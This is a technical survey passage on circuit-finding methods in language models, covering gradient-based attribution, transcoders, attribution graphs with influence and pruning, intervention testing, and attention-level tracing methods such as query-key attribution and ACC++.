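*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduces UNPACK, a method that uses neither gradients nor a second prompt. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the answer's logit and passes it back as credit. A head's credit goes first to the positions it attends to, and then to the earlier components that contributed to its queries, keys and values. An MLP block's credit goes to the components that drove its active neurons. The process repeats until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

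UNPACK divides credit according to the size of each contribution, so a query still gets some credit when the softmax is flat. It also labels each step as query, key or value. It was tested on 100 indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small by tracing back from the circuit's known heads and checking whether the expected senders ranked in the top 100. S-inhibition heads always did as senders to the name movers' queries, and they usually ranked first. Previous-token heads did in 98% of traces from the induction heads' keys, with a median rank of 3.

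These rankings cover only the type of input named in the 2022 circuit, and a researcher studying an unknown circuit would not have that information. They also leave out layer 0, which contains two of the three published duplicate-token heads. The authors have tested UNPACK only on the indirect object task. The indirect object received the most credit on 1% to 97% of prompts, depending on which of six versions they used.

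UNPACK divides credit for what happened in one run, so its scores do not predict what a patch would do. A component can receive a lot of credit even if a backup would replace it. The paper presents the method as a complement to interventions.

### How far the estimates agree

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On the same example, the two methods' scores for attention heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. To build each method's circuit for a task, the researchers kept the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. The overlap between the two methods' circuits, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit, was 0.23. If the circuits were the same size, they would share about 37% of their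 components. For circuits of individual neurons, the overlap was 0.16.

Some of this disagreement arises because the two methods measure different things. Li and Subramani took RelP's gradients on the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to denoising, while EAP-IG averages gradients over blends of both prompts. Their version of RelP also treats attention weights as constants, so it ignores effects through queries and keys. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is estimation error, or use either method to check the other.

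Ablation is a better test of which list is useful. Li and Subramani set each circuit's activations to zero and compared the damage with that from removing the same number and type of random components. Averaged over models and tasks, removing EAP-IG's circuits of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy more than removing random components did, by 56% of the original accuracy. For RelP's circuits, the difference was only 11%. EAP-IG chose mostly MLP blocks in some models (over 90% of the circuit in both Gemma models), and its circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so part of the damage may come from removing blocks that the model needs for any task.

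For neurons, the extra loss was almost the same, at 49% for EAP-IG and 50% for RelP, even though the two methods selected mostly different neurons. A set of neurons can therefore pass an ablation test without being the only set that matters, or even the main one.

### Screen with gradients, confirm by patching

Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and later evidence supports using it that way. A researcher can rank all components by the size of their estimates and then patch them in that order. Patching reveals which components the estimate wrongly ranked high, but the researcher never reaches the ones it wrongly ranked low, so those errors go undetected.

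The choice of estimate should therefore depend on what is easiest to miss. For single pairs of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* method. For sets of prompts, their recommendation depends on the component. For attention, they recommend recomputing the softmax but leaving out GradDrop, and for neurons, ordinary attribution patching. They are less confident about whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change and the straight-line assumption is weaker. Their tests mostly used noising. On the indirect object task, AtP* was notably worse at predicting the effects of denoising, for reasons they could not explain, so candidates for denoising need more checking.

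They suggest looking for missed components by patching random subsets of the components below the cutoff. Comparing the subsets that include a component with those that don't estimates its effect. With enough subsets, this also gives an upper limit on the largest effect the screening missed. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it can fail for components that matter only in combination.

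Path patching is still necessary to show which receivers carry the effects of confirmed components. Link scores can suggest where to start, but a low score for a link into a query or key is only weak evidence that the link is unimportant, unless the estimate recomputed the softmax.

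## Building an attribution graph from transcoders

The circuits described so far consist mostly of attention heads and MLP blocks, each of which can do many unrelated jobs. An attribution graph uses a much smaller unit, the learned feature, and shows how the features active on one prompt affect one another and the predicted word. A feature's score includes all the paths from it to the output, so it can be high even without a direct link. To build the graph, researchers first replace the model's MLP blocks with networks that are easier to trace.

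### Why an MLP block breaks the trace

Researchers look for features because a person can often name them, such as "Polish surnames", while single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature usually combines many neurons.

This makes it hard to trace a feature on one side of an MLP block to a feature on the other. The signal passes through many neurons, and each applies its own nonlinear function. A gradient gives the strength of the link on one prompt, but that strength can change on another. In the earlier example B = ReLU(A + C − 2), if A is 1, the gradient from A to B is 0 when C is 0 and 1 when C is 2.

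Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that patching on one prompt may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature. It can't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature always does. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer but doesn't show how important the link is on any single prompt.

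### How a transcoder bridges the block

A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. For an input x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines what activates it. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what it writes to the residual stream. Training minimizes

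‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Once a transcoder stands in for each MLP block, a feature's output reaches the next feature without passing through a layer of neurons. At a single token, only the residual stream lies between them, and the stream just adds things up. With the normalization scale fixed, feature i therefore contributes this much to the input of a later feature j:

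z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Here d_i is the decoder vector of feature i and e_j is the encoder vector of feature j. Their dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same on every prompt, and only the activation z_i changes. If the dot product is 0.5, feature i contributes 2 to the input of feature j when z_i is 4, and nothing when z_i is 0.

Features also affect later tokens through attention heads. Through each head, an earlier token's residual stream x contributes the attention weight times (W_OVᵀ e_j) · x, where W_OV is the head's combined output-value matrix. Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention weight as given. To find a circuit, they start from one feature, keep only its strongest contributors, and repeat for each of those.

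They tried this on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. They traced the circuit from features in the layer 10 MLP, through head 1 in layer 9, back to layer 0 features that respond to two-digit numbers. This agrees with the earlier neuron-level analysis of the same circuit. They then kept only the layer 10 features whose activations varied most across 100 prompts and set the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved the behavior better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply because it raised the scores of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not fully recover the original model's performance, so the trace missed some of what the MLP does.

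### Features that write to several layers

Transcoders trained on each layer separately tend to produce long, repetitive chains of features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. One likely reason is that the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so a model has to keep amplifying information to keep it readable.

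Their solution is the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features' activations are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

and the reconstructed MLP output is

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

The matrix E_ℓ holds the encoder vectors for layer ℓ, and D_1→ℓ holds the vectors that layer 1 features write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

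L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

In these formulas, y_ℓ is the real MLP output, d_i is the concatenation of feature i's decoder vectors, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second loss roughly counts the active features. A strongly active feature adds little more to this loss than a moderately active one.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

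Cross-layer features shorten the graph. For an analogy about capitals, the average path from the input tokens to the output had 2.3 links with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can skip steps that the model takes.

### A replacement model for one prompt

Replacing all of a model's MLP blocks with transcoder features gives a replacement model. The replacement for the research model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy ones, where the original was at least 80% confident. Errors also build up from layer to layer, so the replacement model is a poor guide to any single prediction.

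For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model:

1. Replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features.
2. Freeze the attention weights and the normalization scales at their values from the original model's run on this prompt.
3. At every layer and token, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. In the graph, this difference becomes an error node.

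The error nodes supply whatever the features miss, so the local model's activations and logits are now guaranteed to match the original's exactly. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way, and they may respond differently if something changes.

### Nodes, edges and why they add up

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the input tokens' embeddings, the active features, the error nodes and the most likely output logits. A feature that is active at two tokens counts as two nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

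A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the source's activation and

w_s→t = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · (J_ℓ e_t)

The sum runs over the layers that s writes to before t reads the stream. The vector d_s,ℓ is what s writes to layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of the target t. The matrix J_ℓ accounts for every path from that write to t through the residual stream and the attention heads' output-value matrices, with the attention weights frozen. If t is a logit, the matching unembedding vector replaces e_t.

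A feature's preactivation, the number that enters its activation function, is the sum of its incoming edges plus any fixed bias. The residual stream that the feature reads is the sum of everything earlier nodes wrote, and each part has passed only through linear steps. The feature takes the dot product of its encoder vector with that sum, which equals the sum of the dot products with the separate parts, and these separate dot products are the edges.

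*DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the same method to image-generating diffusion models, explains why the graph divides up a feature's preactivation instead of its activation. The division is exact, and it still gives information when the feature is inactive and its activation is zero.

The edges are linear, unlike in attribution patching, so one backward pass from a target gives the exact size of all its incoming edges, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer*. These sizes are exact only for the local replacement model. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), computing a graph took from a few seconds for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. The researchers limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes.

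Attention heads are not nodes, so an edge counts as direct even if it runs through several heads. This is the reverse of Wang and colleagues' convention for MLP blocks. The edges account for the information that heads carry between tokens, but not for why a head attends to one token rather than another.

### Influence over paths of every length

A feature's edge to the logit gives only its direct effect. To include indirect effects, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, so that each target's incoming weights add up to 1. If M is the matrix of these weights, the influence matrix is

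M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

M contains paths with one edge, M² contains paths with two, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. In the paper's notation, the formula is B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. In the following example, A and B instead stand for features, e is the only input token, and y is the only logit.

| Target | Incoming edges | Normalized weights |
|---|---|---|
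| A | e: 2 | e: 1 |
| B | A: 3, e: 1 | A: 0.75, e: 0.25 |
| y | B: 4, e: 1 | B: 0.8, e: 0.2 |

Adding up the paths to y gives:

| Node | One edge | Two edges | Three edges | Influence on y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A | 0 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| e | 0.2 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 | 1 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 | 1.0 |

Feature A has no edge to y, but its influence is 0.6. An indirect contributor appears in an attribution graph as a node with high influence and a weak or missing edge to the logit. Like total effects, influence scores are not shares of the output, and here they add up to 2.4. If the graph has several logits, a node's influence is its average influence on them, weighted by the logits' probabilities.

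In this example, influence also predicts what happens if we remove A. B's input falls from 4 to 1, so B's edge to y also falls from 4 to 1, and the logit drops from 5 to 2, a loss of 60%. But influence doesn't account for thresholds, so the prediction holds only if B stays active. If B had a threshold of 2, it would switch off, and the logit would drop to 1, a loss of 80%.

It also hides whether a path raises or lowers the logit. If B's edge to y were −4, the influence scores would be the same, although A and B would now lower the logit. The input e would still score 1.0, even though its direct path would raise the logit while its other two paths lowered it. Large inputs that mostly cancel out also get large weights. If a target receives 10 from one feature and −9 from another, their weights are 0.53 and 0.47, although together they contribute only 1. To find out whether a feature raises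 or lowers the logit, a researcher has to multiply the signs of the original edges along each path.

### Pruning and error nodes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues do this in two steps:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the logits, and keep the highest until they account for 80% of the total.
2. Recalculate influence in the smaller graph. Score each edge by its normalized weight times its target's influence, and keep the highest until they account for 98% of the total.

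This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The team chose the thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable and describes them as arbitrary. The table shows how the node threshold affects the graph for one prompt. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens, with removed nodes counted as errors.

| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
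|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning can remove indirect contributors. In the example with A and B, the cumulative share is 42% for e, 75% after adding B and 100% after adding A, so the published rule with a threshold of 80% keeps e and B but drops A. Nodes in a real graph have smaller shares, but a group of weak features with the same function could still all be pruned. Raising the threshold may restore an indirect contributor that seems to be missing.

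Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one has to stop there. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the input tokens instead of ending at an error node. On one prompt from a patent text, cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). The longer paths in the per-layer graph probably account for much of this gap, because losses compound with each step. If each step explains 80% of its input, 64% is left after two steps and 41% after four.

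Sometimes error nodes hide the whole mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had activated the refusal features. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations built similar graphs for open models. They also found many cases in which error nodes hid the important part of the circuit.

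### Testing a graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model need testing. The usual test is to change a feature and see whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. Cross-layer transcoders complicate this test because each feature writes to many layers. For example, if a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, the original model's layer 3 MLP may already respond to the change at layer 2. Adding the feature's change to both layers during an ordinary run could then count its effect twice.

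Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its MLP outputs and attention weights.
2. Choose a range of layers. For each layer in the range, add to the saved MLP output the change that the feature's new activation would make there.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these new values, and let the MLP blocks after the range recompute. The attention weights stay frozen throughout.

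This method confirms direct edges almost automatically. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of a word X. If we suppress A, the same fixed weights that gave the edge from A to B also determine how much B's input changes. When the range ends at the layer where B reads, this result is guaranteed. The responses of C and X are not, because they depend on what the original MLP blocks do after B has changed. Therefore, only effects two or more steps downstream can count as evidence for the graph.

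If the range covers every layer, no MLP block recomputes, so the experiment tests nothing. If the range extends past C, it cancels the response that the researcher wants to see. Iterative patching avoids this by also recomputing the features inside the range. But it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations, so errors can build up, and it relies more on the replacement model that it is supposed to check. The *circuit-tracer* library offers both methods and uses iterative patching by default.

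### An acronym, traced and tested

One of the paper's main examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote a letter in a particular position, such as "say _A" for the middle letter. The "say _A" features feed "say DA_", which promotes acronyms that start with those two letters, and then "say DAG". Each label stands for one or more features with the same role.

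The "Analytics" features affect the logit mostly indirectly, through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", all in layer 13 or later. To test the graph, the team multiplied each group's normal activations by −1. Suppressing "Analytics" or "Digital" in this way also weakened "say DA_", as the graph predicts. This result tests the graph only to the extent that the change reached "say DA_" through the letter features, because a direct edge from the suppressed group to "say DA_" would have produced some of the weakening automatically.

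Suppressing "say _A" at a strength of −1 had only a minor effect on the logit. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the group having only one feature, compared with six for "say D_", and to its influence passing through "say DA_". At −5, the effect became visible. This supports the claim that the group can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence about what the group does in the normal run, because the feature never takes such a value there.

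The team often needed strong interventions of this kind. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so setting a few of them to zero leaves the rest of the mechanism working. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect on the output. A successful result therefore shows that a group of features can push the answer in the predicted direction, but it is only weak evidence that the graph gives the correct size of the effect.

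The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. The team suspects it mainly affects where the heads attend, which the graph doesn't capture because it holds the attention weights fixed.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether influence is a useful score. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in turn and measured the effect on the output as a KL divergence. Of three scores, influence predicted this effect best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the logit and then the size of its activation. Including indirect paths therefore improved the prediction, as one would expect if many of the features act through others.

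They next tested influence between pairs of features. They ablated each feature in a range of three layers, starting with the one it reads from, and recorded how much the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the graph's influence scores was 0.72. Few pairs had high influence but no response, or the reverse. The correlation probably overstates how well the graphs predict indirect effects, because it also includes direct links, many of which constrained patching confirms automatically. The paper does not give a separate correlation for pairs connected only through other features.

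A third experiment compared the local replacement model with the original as a whole. The team made the same change to both models and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions), and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Both measures got steadily worse over the following layers. The predicted size of the change became inaccurate faster than its direction, possibly because the local model's normalization scale stays frozen when the stream changes.

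This decay matters most for indirect contributors, since their effects pass through several layers. A short chain between neighboring layers is fairly likely to hold in the original model, but a chain from an early feature to the output needs to be tested with its own intervention. The experiment also froze attention weights in both models, so the similarity would probably be lower if those weights could change.

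### Open models and tools

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version of the method, consisting of the *circuit-tracer* library and Neuronpedia, a website where users can build graphs without writing code. Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat an earlier experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The model's top answer to "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" was Austin, with a probability of 44%. The graph contained features for Texas between Dallas and the answer. The team multiplied the activations of these features by −4 and added features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, at ten times their usual strength. Sacramento became the top answer with 30%, and Austin fell to 9%.

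The library does not train transcoders, so it works only with models for which someone has already done so. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which describes version 0.5.0, lists the following:

| Model | Parameters | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | Yes | No |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Yes | No |
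| GPT-OSS | 20B | No | Yes |

Google DeepMind has released further transcoders for Gemma 3, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues describe in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The release has per-layer transcoders for every layer of all five model sizes, up to 27 billion parameters, but it has cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million and 1-billion models. For most larger open models, researchers therefore have to use per-layer transcoders, which give longer paths. According to the joint report that Lindsey and colleagues introduce, cross-layer transcoders generally gave better replacement scores even with the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic.

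Building a graph takes little computation compared with training transcoders. It requires a graphics processor with about 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Training a cross-layer transcoder takes far more computation because each feature needs a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one. For a 16-layer model with the same number of features in each layer, this means 136 sets of decoder vectors instead of 16. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) introduced a library that handles this training and passes the result to *circuit-tracer*. The table compares one of the *CLT-Forge* training runs with two estimates by Ameisen and colleagues, in hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor.

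| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (actual run) | 1 million | 300 million | 136 |
| Gemma 2 2B (estimate) | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B (estimate) | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

Storage can be as big an obstacle as computing time. The activations for the Llama run would have taken up about 20 TB, but Draye and colleagues compressed them to about 4 TB. The run took 17 hours on eight processors. They report a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for their transcoders.

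A design that takes less compute adds a skip connection, a linear shortcut from the MLP block's input to its output, to per-layer transcoders. It seemed promising, but the evidence is mixed. McDougall and colleagues found that it lowered the reconstruction error and that fewer nodes were needed to reach a given share of influence, though they show the second result for only one prompt. In the joint report's tests on GPT-2, skip connections also lowered the reconstruction error but did not improve replacement scores. The researchers suspect that the shortcut passes on errors from earlier layers. Training the transcoders to match the model's final output had a similar result. The transcoders reproduced the model's behavior more closely, with the KL divergence falling from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs did not explain more of that behavior, as the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to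 0.705.

Researchers who want to know only what fine-tuning changed don't need to model the whole MLP. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) keep the original model's MLP blocks and train a transcoder on the difference between them and the fine-tuned ones. These transcoders needed an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders, and the method worked on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In the smaller model, graphs built from these features traced words of hesitation such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, 2.5% of the total. Removing those features shortened the model's responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. The method leaves the original MLP blocks unexplained, and they found that the hesitation depended largely on computation in the original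 model.

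## Influence through attention patterns and suppressed features

A standard attribution graph includes only active features and treats every attention weight as fixed. It therefore omits components that change where a later head attends or keep a later feature inactive. These components can determine the model's answer, so researchers have developed other ways to find them.

### What frozen attention hides

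Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues built a graph for this prompt, with edges from "Sally" features at the earlier "Sally" token to "say Sally" features and to the logit. The graph shows that the model copied "Sally", but not why it copied from that position. The usual explanation is induction, in which the model copies "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word. In this explanation, the first "Aunt" changes the key at "Sally", but the graph has no edges for effects on keys or queries.

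The same problem appeared with a multiple-choice question that asks when World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In the graph, the answer "B" came from the "B" token and from a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". Nothing in the graph showed how the model had picked out 1945. The team found three "correct answer" features that were active on the right option, and interventions showed that they affected the model's choice, but the graph could not show how. On many other prompts, this gap made the graphs "essentially useless".

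### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Before the softmax, a head gives each position a score, which is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Both vectors are linear functions of the residual stream, so

score = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q is the stream at the position doing the attending, x_k is the stream at the position it might attend to, and W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. A sparse autoencoder can write x_q as a sum of features f_i with activations a_i, and x_k as a sum of features f_j with activations b_j. Then

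score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + remainder

Each term in the breakdown corresponds to one feature on the query side and one on the key side, except for a remainder that contains the biases and the autoencoder's errors. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call this breakdown query-key attribution in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

Suppose the Aunt Sally prompt also mentioned a friend called Tom. The table gives made-up scores for the two names.

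| Query side | Key side | Score for "Sally" | Score for "Tom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An aunt's name comes next" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 3 | 0 |
| Constant bias | "Any name" | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 | 1 |

If these were the only two positions, the softmax would give "Sally" a weight of 0.95 and "Tom" 0.05. The "any name" term raises both scores equally, so it does not help explain why the head attends more to "Sally". Attention weights depend on the differences between scores, so a large term matters only if it differs between positions. Kamath and colleagues calculate the terms for all positions, including negative ones, but they still have to search by hand for the ones that lower another position's score.

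The number of terms is another difficulty. With 100 active features at each position, one head's score for a single pair of positions includes 10,000 feature pairs. The computation may also be spread over several heads, each with its own W_QK. Ameisen and colleagues call this attention superposition, and it can make the breakdown for one head incomplete or even misleading. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's position, so part of the score may reflect position rather than any feature.

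*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns each pair into a readable rule of the form "if one feature occurs at an earlier position and another at the current position, an output feature becomes more or less likely."

### What the breakdown showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To connect these scores to an attribution graph, researchers need to know which heads carried each edge. An edge between two transcoder features can pass through many different sequences of heads, and their number grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. Head h then contributes

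a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × α_h

to the edge from feature s to feature t. The a's are the features' activations, the v's are their vectors, O_h V_h is the head's output-value matrix, and α_h is its attention weight between the two positions. The drawback is that edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt in question.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the answer. Their attention scores depended on features that marked "Sally" as a name and others that marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had carried information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" token. Their scores came mostly from "first name" features in the query and features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", in the key.

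To test this account, the team picked the heads that contributed most, about 3% to 10% of all heads. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only when calculating those heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The values that the heads copied were unchanged, so this is good evidence that the features act through the keys. When the team froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate by attending to "Sally".

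On the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to the option with active "correct answer" features. Part of this preference came from a constant bias in the query, so the heads probably favor correct answers on other prompts too. Signs that the prompt was a multiple-choice question strengthened the preference. When the team suppressed the "correct answer" features at option B and added them at A or C, the model's answer changed. The team could not fully trace how the model computes these features, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

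Sometimes the choice of head matters more than the features it copies. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that decided the answer got strong input from fairly general features at "banana". These inputs did not explain the difference, but different heads carried them. "Concordance" heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and "discordance" heads did so when the two did not match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A graph with frozen attention would show the inputs from "banana" but not the comparison that determined which heads carried them.

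These labels describe what the heads do on a few prompts, and the team does not expect them to cover everything the heads do. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for studying a head's behavior over a much wider range of text, which can show whether a label is too narrow.

### Tracing the signals between heads

Another approach is to find which earlier components caused a head to attend to a position. Researchers first tried this on GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. *Talking Heads* (2024) studied how the four S-inhibition heads influence name mover head 9.9 through small parts of the residual stream, and *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced portions of the circuit by identifying the features that heads use to communicate. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) developed a general method, and *Finding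 Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) improved it.

The improved method, ACC++, splits W_QK into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. A candidate signal is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one of these directions. The method then works as follows:

1. Start with the heads that directly affect the answer's logit, and choose a position that one of them attends to.
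2. List all candidate signals that enter the head's query or key.
3. Estimate how much each signal affects the attention weight, including the competition from other positions.
4. Remove the strongest signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the links in the circuit.
5. Repeat for the heads that sent these signals.

This method takes one run of the model and no second prompt. For indirect object prompts in GPT-2 small, it gave an average of 85 nodes and 154 links. The 2025 version, which approximated the softmax with a linear function, gave an average of 205 nodes and 639 links.

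Franco and colleagues found that head 9.9 receives different signals depending on the order of the names. If the right name comes second, as in "John and Mary", four heads mark it as the second item in a pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to the match. If the right name comes first, the signals reflect more general features of sentence structure. Path patching would not show this difference if it averaged over both orders.

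In a trace of Gemma 2 2B answering "Austin" to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the layer 17 MLP block writes a signal at the last token that makes head 5 in layer 18 attend to "Dallas". The block is an indirect contributor, and a standard graph has no edge for its effect on the head's query.

A language model wrote descriptions of the signals, and a second test checked whether each description fit the signal's strongest examples better than random text. The descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, but a description can pass this test without being accurate. ACC++ also does not trace why an MLP block wrote a signal. The removal step tests only the attention weight, so researchers need a separate intervention to find out whether a signal affects the answer. On the indirect object task, removing some of the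 signals often affected performance, although it hardly changed the residual stream.

Researchers who suspect that a head uses a particular feature can test for it without going through all the pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) compares a query with two sets of keys, one that matches it in the chosen feature and one that doesn't, with everything else held constant. The difference between the average query-key products shows which directions the head uses to match that feature. In a small artificial model, the method found the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions to store the features separately. The method can find only features that researchers think to test.

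When a computation is spread over many attention heads, training a replacement for the attention layers can make it easier to trace. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention layers with a larger set of sparse units, much as transcoders replace MLP blocks. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs include attention nodes and list the features, alone and in pairs, that contribute most to each node's attention.

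*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that it uses fewer attention connections. Over ten graphs, the retrained GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. In one example, five heads accounted for 80%, compared with more than forty in the original. These simpler graphs describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

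### How much of an effect runs through attention

Repeating an intervention with all later attention weights frozen is one way to measure the importance of the attention route. The part of the effect that disappears depended on changes in attention. This share varies widely between interventions.

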